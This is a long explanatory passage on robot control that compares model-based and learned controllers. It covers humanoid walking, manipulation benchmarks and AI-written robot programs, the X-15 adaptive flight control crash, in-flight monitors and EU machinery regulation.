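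In simulation, the correction widened the range of forward speeds the robot could follow by about 78%. It also stopped the knees from colliding in fast turns and let the robot cross uneven ground, although it had been trained only on flat ground. A network trained without the model-based controller covered a similar range of speeds, but by rapidly vibrating the robot's ankles to glide across the floor. The hybrid took three to four hours to train, compared with 30 minutes for the plain network. Under the hybrid controller, the physical MIT Humanoid walked forwards and sideways and turned, but the researchers avoided harder tests for fear of damaging it.

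Kamohara and colleagues instead put the learned part before the optimisation. Their network adjusts the model's predicted accelerations, the timing of the steps and the path of the swinging foot, and model predictive control then computes the forces. This raised the success rate on the ten-centimetre stairs from 1% to 86%. Most of that improvement came from adjusting the foot's path, as versions that did not adjust it succeeded in at most 2% of runs. On a surface with patches of friction as low as 0.1, the success rate rose from 19% to 100%, and with patches as low as 0.05, from 5% to 74%.

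Learning can also set the weights and model parameters of model predictive control, as in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026). In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid recovered from sideways pushes sooner and with less effort using the learned settings than using the original ones. The pushes were mild, at 18 newtons for a tenth of a second.

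### Humanoids in 2026

Gu's August 2026 dissertation, *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, combines these methods on real humanoids. Gu started with a model-based controller for Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The controller models the robot as an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a constant height, and uses this model to compute the next foothold.

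A network first learned to copy this controller, then trained by reinforcement learning on harder ground. Ordinary further training tended to ruin the gait, so Gu added a penalty for departing from the original controller. The penalty's weight is 5 × exp(−v²/0.0159), where v is the vertical speed of the centre of mass in metres per second. The weight is 5 at zero vertical speed, where the pendulum model fits, about 2.7 at 0.1 metres per second, and almost zero at 0.3. On a slope, the network can therefore depart from the original controller, whose assumptions no longer hold there.

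Gu tested the results on the physical robot, including on a board covered with poppy seeds or olive oil:

| Controller | Top speed | Success on the slippery board | Slopes, uneven ground and sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model-based controller | 0.5 m/s | 0% | Failed on slopes and uneven ground |
| Network with a constant penalty | 1.1 m/s | 0% | Crossed all three |
| Network with no penalty | Over 1.0 m/s, but unsafe | 40% | Not tried |
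| Network with the varying penalty | 1.5 m/s | 100% | Crossed all three |

A network trained by reinforcement learning alone also failed on the board and was too unsafe to test outdoors. The 100% comes from only five trials. The original controller is simpler than full model predictive control, so the table does not compare learning with the best model-based walking.

On a second humanoid, the Booster T1, Gu used one trained network to move the body and another to plan its movements. The system completed over 90% of its tasks in simulation, but only 50% to 75% on the real robot, depending on the task, with 20 trials of each. The robot occasionally tripped, and some grasps failed. Random variation in training has to be of the right kind to close the reality gap. Adding noise to the planner's observations, for example, made performance worse. With errors of about one centimetre, success at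 picking up a box fell from 70% to 25%.

Research on model-based walking has continued alongside this work. For the two-legged robot Cassie, Gu combined model predictive control with temporal logic, which can express requirements such as recovering from a push within two steps. The approach was also field-tested on a naval ship.

### What engineers can still check

Model predictive control is easier to inspect because engineers can read its friction limit, look at the movement it predicts and see which conditions restrict the plan. The learned controller for the B1 has no explicit friction limit. It lost points for sliding during training, and engineers have to test it to find out how it behaves on a given floor. The training range of 0.4 to 1.1 shows which floors its designers considered, but it doesn't guarantee how the controller will behave, even within that range.

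Model predictive control and reinforcement learning differ less in how they handle torque limits than they first appear to. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz cap their network's output at what the motors can deliver, so the limit holds whatever the network computes. The model predictive controllers for HECTOR and the MIT Humanoid leave torque out of their plans. Friction limits are harder to enforce because they depend on the floor. A friction constraint restricts only the planned forces, so the foot can still slip if the assumed coefficient is wrong or the foot lands early.

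Even a correct friction condition would not guarantee that the robot stays upright. In HECTOR's problem, staying upright is part of the objective that the controller optimises, and none of the conditions forbids a fall. On the ten-centimetre stairs, the robot failed 99 times out of 100 under a controller that had all these conditions built in. Gu's method for Cassie also puts its logical requirement into the objective, so a plan that violates it is penalised but still allowed.

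In hybrid controllers, what engineers can verify depends on how the network and the model are combined. If a network adjusts the inputs to model predictive control, the optimisation must still satisfy its constraints before it outputs any forces. Torques that a network adds after the optimisation can violate those constraints. On the MIT Humanoid, the learned torques almost directly opposed the planned ones around the moment a foot touched down, so the plan poorly predicts what the robot does when friction matters most. If a model is used only to guide training, the finished network doesn't enforce the model's constraints, and engineers who want a guarantee have to add a safety filter.

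## Robots that handle objects: the debate over data and engineering

A walking robot mostly touches the ground, and simulators represent that contact well enough to train networks that work on real machines. A robot that puts away groceries touches a different object every few seconds, and each one may slide, bend or break. This kind of work, called manipulation, is the hardest case for hand design because engineers cannot write down most of the physics or list most of the objects. It is also hard for learning because robots have produced little data.

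### Why contact resists modelling

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. The forces between a gripper and an object depend on the exact shape of their edges, how much each material deforms, and friction, which varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

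Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) add in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations of motion change abruptly when a tool goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. During contact, position and force also depend on each other. Suppose an arm and a table together behave like a spring that takes 20 newtons to compress by a millimetre. If the table is three millimetres higher than the model assumes, an arm sent to touch its surface will press with 60 newtons. If engineers soften the arm to, say, half a newton per millimetre, the force falls to 1.5 newtons, but the arm places things less accurately.

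Soft materials and unfamiliar objects make planning even harder. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled towel has no short description that a planner can use. And nobody can measure every object in a home beforehand.

### Moving a moka pot to the stove

One task from LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks, is to put a moka pot on a stove. A classical program divides the work into stages, using functions like those in Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*:

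1. A detector marks the pixels in the camera image that belong to the pot. Today this is usually a trained network.
2. A depth camera turns those pixels into points in space, from which the program estimates where the pot is and which way it faces.
3. A grasp planner proposes places for the gripper to close.
4. A solver computes the joint angles that would bring the gripper there, and a motion planner looks for a path without collisions.
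5. The arm follows the path, closes the gripper and lifts. The program then locates the stove, plans a second path and releases the pot.
6. A careful program takes another picture and tries again if the pot is not on the stove.

Engineers can inspect the result of every stage. If the second stage estimates the pot's position two centimetres too far to the left, the later stages will run correctly but the robot will miss the pot, and engineers can find the cause in the log.

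The learned alternative is a vision-language-action model, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. People steer robot arms by remote control through many tasks while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. Training adjusts a network until it reproduces the recorded motions from the images and a written instruction. In use, one part of the network processes the current camera images and an instruction such as "put the moka pot on the stove", and another part outputs a short arm motion. The robot carries out the motion, takes new images and repeats. The network never outputs the pot's position as a number that anyone could check. But nobody has to write a grasp planner, and the robot can learn behaviors such as grasping again after a slip if the demonstrations contain them.

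LIBERO-PRO changes the tasks slightly to see what a model has learned. For example, it may swap the positions of the pot and a frying pan, or leave the scene alone and ask for the pan instead. According to Fu and colleagues, π0.5, which had trained on demonstrations of the original tasks, succeeded in about 25% of trials with swapped positions and in fewer than 1% with a changed instruction. Its movements apparently depended more on the familiar scene than on the instruction. A system in which language models write the classical program succeeded in about 20% and 16%, respectively. Both rates are low, but they varied much less with the type of change than π0.5's did.

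### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025 the robotics conference ICRA closed with a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of the debate in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. The organisers assigned the sides, so each opening speaker made the strongest case for a position they held only in part.

Three speakers argued for data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the arguments of the two from MIT, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere and no first-principles model captures tasks such as folding laundry. Rus's group records people cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, to train robots for such tasks. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core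 and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. The third speaker, Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, argued that robotics has split into communities with separate methods. *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, a roboticist's account of the event, reports Garg's view that data gives these communities a common foundation and that much empirical work must come before theory.

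Aude Billard of EPFL, a Swiss university, was the first to argue for models. Billard accepted that robots need data but held that only a model conveys understanding, and that a robot benefits from new information rather than more of the same. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said that intelligence combines prior knowledge with data, which leaves open how much of each to use. Without models, Kaelbling warned, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Frank Park of Seoul National University criticised the amount of energy and human labour that the data-driven approach requires, and pointed out that a system that handles over 99% of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest. Park added that a foundation model (a large general model trained on broad data) stops being one if engineers build enough physics into it.

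The speakers disagreed less than the motion suggests. Garg ended up favouring a hybrid, and Tedrake said that robotics would probably need both data and models, though which should come first was unsettled. A question about synthetic data showed that the two approaches overlap, because such data comes from a simulator, which is a hand-written model. When someone raised safety, Goldberg, the moderator, cited a lightweight robot that had shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, using no learning. One successful shave is weak statistical evidence, but it shows that engineers can control delicate contact without training demonstrations when they know the task in advance.

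### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg's own argument concerns time. It has three steps:

- A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. For scale, someone reading 240 words a minute without a break would get through 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years.
- The largest reported set of robot demonstrations holds about one year of recordings. Many people and robots working at once produced it in just under a year.
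- At one year of data per year, a robot data set as large as the language model's would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg sees no easy substitute. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover exact finger and object motions from two-dimensional images. Factory robots work around the clock, but they mostly repeat a few movements.

Goldberg proposes starting with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide a job into modules based on geometry and physics, add learned parts where these help, and put the robots to work commercially. The data the robots collect on the job helps engineers improve them and prepare them for related tasks. Robots from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted over 100 million parcels. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in when that happens. This work has produced 22 years of data in four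 years, or 5.5 years of data per year, which is much faster than data has been collected from demonstrations. But all this data comes from parcel sorting, and a general-purpose robot needs more varied data.

Goldberg accepts that learned control will win eventually and disputes only how soon. The weakest part of the 100,000-year calculation is its assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. If the rate started at one year of data per year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a reply from the data side, gives reasons to expect faster collection. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost, and hand-held tools let people record demonstrations without a robot. The models also train on web images and human video, so robots need not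 supply all the data. The essay acknowledges that human collection has limits and predicts that robots will gather much of their later data on their own.

*Will Data Solve Robotics?* applies the same figure to conventional engineering and doubts that 100,000 years of it would do better, since engineers could keep adding special cases without understanding the problem. Results from September 2026 also cast doubt on the assumption in Goldberg's calculation that a general robot needs its own data on the scale of a language model's.

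### Familiar tasks and new ones

Trained models do well on tasks close to their demonstrations. In a test reported in *Copper-Policy* (2026), π0.5 received 300 demonstrations of each of three tasks: folding a towel, putting away a banana and stacking bowls. It then fully succeeded in 47 of 50 real-robot trials on each task, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 84% and 98%. Most published tests are less informative. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) finds that they are narrow and usually involve fewer than 15 trials. Even with 15 trials, a robot whose true success rate is 70% could succeed 14 times.

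Success rates are much lower on harder and more varied tests. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, with a leaderboard run by a non-profit foundation. The simulated scenes contain up to 25 distracting objects. On 10 September 2026, the best of 40 trained models on the leaderboard averaged 19% success in simulation, and π0.5 averaged 7%.

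Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, then ran OpenAI's general language model GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, 50 times each. It received camera images and the robot's state, chose each position for the grippers, and had no fine-tuning for the robot. Ordinary software converted its choices into joint movements. It came first with 22%, but its strengths differed sharply from those of the best trained model, DM0.5:

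| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes, lighting and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precise placement | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Remembering something no longer in view | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |

Astra often interpreted a task correctly but failed to carry it out physically. It knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block, missed objects on a moving conveyor and fumbled when passing an object from one hand to the other. It built the tower in 2% of trials, while the best trained model did so in 79%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra also received a written description of each task. The results also do not extend to language models in general. GPT-5.5, using the same software, succeeded in 0.9% of trials.

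Later tests support both points. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57% on another simulated benchmark, compared with 43% for the best trained model and 28% for π0.5. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, published in October, tested five trained models on tasks they had not been trained on. None scored above 30% on any task, and models with quite different designs failed in the same ways, which suggests that a new network architecture alone will not fix these failures.

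Combining the two kinds of model may help. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reached 48% on a subset of the RoboDojo tasks when Astra corrected the targets and π0.5 supplied much of the motion. Each attempt still used about 12 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), though direct control by Astra used nearly twice as many.

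### Programs that AI writes

A language model can also write the controller instead of acting as one. It receives a task and a list of functions for seeing and moving, and produces a program that people can read and edit before the robot runs it.

Fu and colleagues measured how much success depends on the functions that people supply. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Success rose when the models could call ready-made functions for whole steps such as grasping, and fell when they had to build those steps from basic parts. Programs written and debugged by seven of the researchers succeeded in 88.5% of trials, and no model matched that at the first attempt. When a system let models see what happened, revise the program and reuse earlier code, it equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

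Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, moved the revising to before the robot starts work. Their evolutionary method treats a whole folder of code as one candidate:

1. A coding agent takes an existing program and the record of its failures.
2. It edits the files, runs them in the simulator, reads the errors and revises.
3. The new program survives only if it scores better than its parent on a small sample of tasks. Some runs also admitted ties.
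4. The search keeps programs that are best on at least one test task, even if they are poor on average, because their descendants may turn out well.
5. The survivor with the highest average becomes the controller, and its code no longer changes.

The EvoStick swarm controllers evolved through random changes to 50 numbers, whereas here the agent rewrites code in response to a diagnosed failure.

The resulting program succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials on the altered LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 12.8% for π0.5 and 18.2% for the system of Fu and colleagues. It had practised on the unaltered tasks without demonstrations. Part of its advantage came from functions people had supplied for perception, grasping and motion, which work wherever the objects stand. On a second benchmark it succeeded in 70% of trials overall but fitted a nut in only one of 100. Elmaaroufi and colleagues ran everything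 in simulation and expect to have to retune constants for real robots.

The best program on that second benchmark contains rules that an experienced engineer might have written. It rejects a grasp if the arm could not also lift from that position, compares two detectors before trusting either, and makes a new plan after a failure instead of repeating the old one. The program evolved without a person writing these rules, though it resembles a hand-designed controller, and it relies on trained networks to see. Engineers can read every line, but a proof about the robot would still depend on an assumption about how accurately the networks locate objects. That assumption was also the weak point of the law-abiding robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid.

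A program fixed in advance also gives up some adaptivity. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one AI write tools for complete motions, such as picking up and placing an object. Two language models then used these tools, succeeding in 24% of trials when they wrote the whole program beforehand and in 56% when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last. On five RoboDojo tasks, the best model succeeded in 15 of 25 trials (60%), close to the 58% of the top trained model on the leaderboard. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, so the gap doesn't show that either is better. The trials were slow, averaging 9 to 20 minutes depending on the model.

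The newest and broadest test, from November 2026, lets coding agents control the robot move by move, write a program or train a network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, gave eight agents one attempt at each of 456 hard simulated tasks. With only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no chance to start over, GPT-6 Astra solved 34%. The researchers then reran 391 of the tasks with extra help:

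| Help given to GPT-6 Astra | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Coding agents are good at software partly because they can run a program, watch it fail and run it again. A real robot that has dropped a glass cannot undo the drop and try again, and the table suggests that this limit hurts performance more than imperfect perception does. Performance fell most in precise work such as assembly, where the agents failed at 34% of steps with full access to the simulator and 80% with sensors alone. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 held a fan's guard more than 36 degrees off its axis, though the fit allowed only five, and pushed until the whole fan moved.

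In one exam task, a football match between humanoid robots, agents chose for themselves whether to use learned control. When the researchers supplied a graphics processor, training software and an example of its use, most agents trained a walking network by reinforcement learning, and they won four of their 20 matches. Without those resources, they wrote walking programs by hand and won none of 20.

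### Safety evidence for contact tasks

These success rates are a poor measure of safety. Ge and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the simulator registered the right final state, so a robot could squeeze too hard or knock things about along the way and still succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on simulation, partly because unsafe actions had damaged equipment in their tests on real robots. AI-written programs have had a similar weakness. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) observes that in earlier systems each skill runs as a straight-line or learned motion regardless of what stands in its path.

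Engineers can specify and enforce limits on contact. A specification can cap the force, how fast it rises and the total impulse, with stricter limits for fragile areas, such as five newtons on a cable. Controllers can limit the energy an arm puts into whatever it touches, and a safety filter can alter a learned command that would exceed a limit. Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain in their survey why proofs remain difficult. A mathematical guarantee that holds while a tool slides may fail when it sticks. The permitted force also depends on friction and on the kind of contact, which the robot has to infer from its sensors.

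The survey also finds that developers lack both recordings of failures and near misses and standard measures of how often and how badly a robot exceeds its force limits. General models still make mistakes when they turn instructions about force, forbidden areas or tolerances into motion. Testing cannot easily make up for these shortcomings, because even 150 trials without an injury would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an injury rate above about one in 50 trials.

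## Learning in service: damaged robots, adaptive flight control and the law

Learning in service makes earlier tests and proofs out of date. Designers sometimes accept this because they cannot foresee every way a robot may break or its surroundings may change. By learning in service, a walking robot has recovered from damage in about a minute. However, a self-adjusting control system contributed to the fatal crash of a rocket plane.

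### Adjusting without changing

A robot can respond to new conditions while its controller stays the same. If someone puts a crate on the back of the quadruped that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz simulated, the sensor readings and torques change, but the network's weights do not, so engineers call the network frozen.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes a controller as uₖ = πₖ(xₖ, rₖ), where xₖ is the robot's state at step k, rₖ is the user's request and uₖ is the command to the motors. In a frozen controller, πₖ is the same function at every step. A controller that learns in service updates πₖ as it collects data, so the same state and request can produce different commands on Monday and Friday.

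Engineers can confine the change to a small part of the controller. For example, the 2025 version of model predictive control estimates disturbances while a legged robot walks. A crate on the robot's back would change the estimate, and the planner would allow for the load, but the rest of the planning problem would stay as engineers wrote it.

### Thirteen thousand gaits and a missing leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues built a six-legged robot that searches for a new gait after it is damaged (*Robots that can adapt like animals*, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine how its joints swing. Its task was to walk as fast as possible, and it estimated its speed with a depth camera.

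Before any damage occurred, a computer built a map of possible gaits in simulation. It sorted them by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, using five levels from 0 to 100%. Six legs with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and each cell can hold one gait. An evolutionary method filled the cells, storing a new gait only if its cell was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million steps, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map contained about 13,000 gaits. Many of these gaits are poor choices for a healthy robot. For example, a gait that hardly uses the middle left leg is useful only when that leg is gone.

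When the robot measures a drop in speed, it searches the map by experiment:

1. It chooses a gait by weighing predicted speed against uncertainty, with some preference for gaits unlike those it has tried. At first all the predictions are equally uncertain, so it starts with the gait that was fastest in simulation.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed.
3. It corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
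4. It stops if the measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed now predicted for any gait in the map. Otherwise it tries another.

The correction comes from a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After a single test, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) × [measured speed of χ − P(χ)]

where P is the speed in simulation, χ is the gait just tested and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical gaits to almost 0 for very different ones. Suppose the first gait reached 0.32 metres per second in simulation, but the damaged robot manages only 0.04, a shortfall of 0.28. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.30 drops to 0.16. A very different gait keeps its prediction of 0.25, and the robot tries it next. If it reaches 0.23 and no other prediction is higher, the search ends. One failed test can therefore rule out a whole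 family of gaits, and the robot never has to work out which leg is broken.

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the results with a widely used hand-designed gait, the tripod gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | After the search | Tripod gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
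| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Most runs achieved the paper's headline figure of under two minutes, but the slowest 5% took 134 seconds or more. The method also let an arm with eight joints reach its target in under two minutes under 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints.

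Most of the learning happened before the damage. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers found no working gait. In service, the robot only corrects its speed estimates and chooses among stored gaits, so engineers could in principle examine all 13,000 in advance. However, they would be simulating an intact robot, and the map ranks gaits only by speed, so a damaged robot has to try a gait to find out whether it will fall over. A small walking robot may lose only a few seconds to a bad trial, but an aircraft cannot safely experiment in the same way.

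### The alternative of a fault table

A damaged robot usually recovers by diagnosing what has broken, then carrying out a plan that engineers prepared for that fault. Cully and colleagues object that the sensors needed for diagnosis are expensive, and that the diagnosis may be wrong or there may be no suitable plan.

The table can also become long. In the experiment, a leg could be shortened, unpowered or missing. For six legs, that makes 18 single faults and 135 combinations of faults on two legs, or 153 entries. The robot's symmetry would reduce that number, but including bent legs and other degrees of shortening would increase it.

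The trials do not show that such a table would perform worse than the search, because the only hand-designed controller in the comparison was the tripod gait, which makes no provision for damage. If the table lists a fault and the robot diagnoses it correctly, a prepared plan could work at once, without eight trials, and engineers could have tested it on a robot with that fault. The search has the clearer advantage when the table does not list the fault. Remote Agent used an approach between these two, in which engineers described how each part could fail and the program derived the repair.

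### How the X-15 set its own gain

The X-15 was a piloted American rocket plane. Three were built, and they made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and an altitude of 108 kilometres. The third plane carried the MH-96, an early adaptive control system from Honeywell. It adjusted one number each for pitch, roll and yaw by a fixed rule that engineers had written. It did not train on data, so it was not machine learning in today's sense.

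That number, the gain, determines how strongly the controls react to an error. Suppose the pilot wants the nose to rise at five degrees per second and it rises at three. With a gain of 0.5, the system moves the tail surfaces by 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree. In very thin air, even a large movement of the tail has little effect, so the gain should be high. In dense air, a gain that high would make the plane overshoot, correct itself and overshoot again.

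The MH-96 adjusted the gain without measuring the air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then tried to keep it there. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the test as

y = |G δ| − k_set

where δ is the system's control signal, G is a filter that passes the frequencies at which instability appears, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. If y is positive, the oscillation is too strong and the gain goes down. If y is negative, the gain goes up.

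The system flew 65 times, and NASA found that it gave pilots nearly the same response in very different flight conditions and that designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to build it. It helped most during re-entry, when it damped the plane's oscillations before the air became dense. It also tolerated changes to the aircraft. When engineers coated one side of the tail with experimental heat-shield material, making it an inch thicker than the other, the plane handled the same. In a ground simulator, the system let pilots fly versions of the X-15 that they could not control without it.

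The flights also exposed weaknesses in the rule. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could lower the gain when the plane needed a high gain. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkages delayed the oscillation that should have brought the gain down, so the gain stayed too high as the air thickened.

Another weakness was that the tail surfaces could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second. If the system commanded faster movement, the corrections arrived late and could make the plane less stable. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch commands used up all the available movement, leaving the plane briefly uncontrollable in roll. In these incidents, large, slow signals also kept the filter from detecting the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

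### The crash of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight of the third X-15, with Major Michael Adams at the controls:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The plane drops from its carrier aircraft and climbs |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing from an experiment's motor begins to disturb the plane's electrical system, and continues for almost three minutes |
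| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the plane starts to drift to the right |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams that the plane is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The plane comes out of the spin into a steep, upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
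| 10:34:54 | The plane begins to break up |

Adams died in the crash. NASA's biographical page *Michael J. Adams* summarises the findings of the joint NASA and Air Force accident board. The board concluded that Adams had let the plane drift off its heading because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had made the controls less effective and added to his workload. The board blamed the adaptive system for the break-up. After the spin, Adams was high enough to have a good chance of recovering, but the oscillation kept the system from reducing its gain as the air thickened. The forces on the plane exceeded 15 times gravity.

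NASA reviewed the accident again in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, who worked on the review, blame Adams less. They trace the accident to management's failure to require environmental testing of the experimental equipment. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting him to the problems, and think an early order to abort would very likely have saved the flight.

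Barshi and colleagues agree with the original board about the break-up. The system had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the plane. They add that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the system off when changing to manual control, as the procedure required. The self-adjusting gain took away a good chance of surviving an accident that it did not start. The 64 earlier flights were weak evidence that the system would be safe in a high-speed dive after a spin, and two of them had already shown how the gain rule could fail.

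### A proof for a rebuilt X-15

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% partway through the climb. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, dived and spun, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a proof of stability, the simulated plane recovered from the same fault and completed its manoeuvre.

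The proof concerns a model of the form

ẋ = Ax + BΛ sat(u) + d

where x describes the aircraft's motion, u is the commanded movement of the control surfaces, A and B describe the aerodynamics, and d is a constant disturbance. The unknown matrix Λ represents lost effectiveness, with an entry of 0.2 for a surface that has lost 80%. The function sat(u) cuts off any command beyond the surface's limit.

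The controller adapts by comparing the plane's motion with a reference model of how it should move. When a control surface has reached its limit, the plane falls short of the reference whatever the controller commands. Adapting to this error could make the commands even larger, so the modern design calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest.

Dydek and colleagues' evidence does not support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, and the 80% loss was their assumption about what the disturbance did. Their simulated plane never recovered from its spin, whereas the real plane's oscillation began after it had recovered. Their proof also deals with a limit on how far a control surface can move, but NASA had traced the loss of control on earlier flights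 to a limit on how fast it could move. The result does show that engineers can design an adaptive controller with a proof that covers some faults of unknown size.

### Neural networks and in-flight monitors

Later work at NASA used neural networks to adapt an aircraft's controls. A network can represent more complicated changes than three gains can, but its behavior after adapting is harder to predict. MIRI's *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents* describes several attempts to keep such systems within bounds. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used reference models to check a controller's inputs and outputs for stability and performance while it ran.

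Researchers at SRI International also worked on the problem. In 2009 John Rushby proposed that engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and derive from it a monitor of the system's performance in use. In 2010 Ashish Tiwari worked on bounded verification, which proves properties only within set limits, for adaptive neural networks. His work was connected with a NASA project on keeping aircraft safe in unexpected adverse conditions.

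Spears favours checking during operation because formal methods have been hard to scale to complex real systems. A monitor has to detect dangerous behaviour early enough for the aircraft to switch to a safe alternative, but it does not need to predict everything a network might learn. The X-15 had problems with both detection and the alternative. Its gain rule relied on detecting oscillation, which other signals could hide. The alternative was for an overloaded pilot to switch the system off, and the plane began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

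The guarantees available today depend on the learning method. Schoellig and colleagues report that reinforcement learning without a model of the robot provides no guarantee by itself. Methods that learn a model and estimate its error can guarantee, with a stated probability, that the robot will respect its limits, but the error estimate depends on assumptions. Some methods, for example, build the model from a fixed set of mathematical functions and underestimate its error if those functions are unsuitable. Tuning an existing controller by experiment can preserve properties that follow from the controller's structure. The six-legged robot used a similar kind of search, but its gaits had no proven properties to preserve.

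### Who must assess a machine that learns

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including industrial robots. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in assessing machines in six higher-risk categories.

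Two of the six categories concern learning. The European Parliament lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. A safety function protects against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A network that stops a robot arm when a person comes close has a safety function, but one that decides how to grip a parcel usually does not. The manufacturer could probably let the gripping network keep learning in service without it falling into these categories, provided that something else keeps people safe.

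The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

- In type examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that each machine matches it.
- In full quality assurance, the body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.
- In unit verification, the body examines the individual machine.

Manufacturers can avoid outside assessment of some less strictly regulated machines by following agreed standards, but not of machines in these two categories. The regulation reserves the stricter list for machines that pose a serious potential risk and have another problem, such as a lack of agreed standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology.

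It is unclear which systems count as self-evolving because the regulation does not define the term, as a commercial guide by Cristal Standards (2025) notes. It could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include the much more common networks that manufacturers train and then freeze before sale. A frozen network that detects people would fall outside these categories on the narrow reading, even though nobody can read its rules, but would face the same procedures as a network that rewrites itself on the broad one. A hand-written rule that adjusts a gain, like the X-15's, would probably fall outside them on either reading because it does not use machine learning, and the regulation does not cover aircraft in any case.

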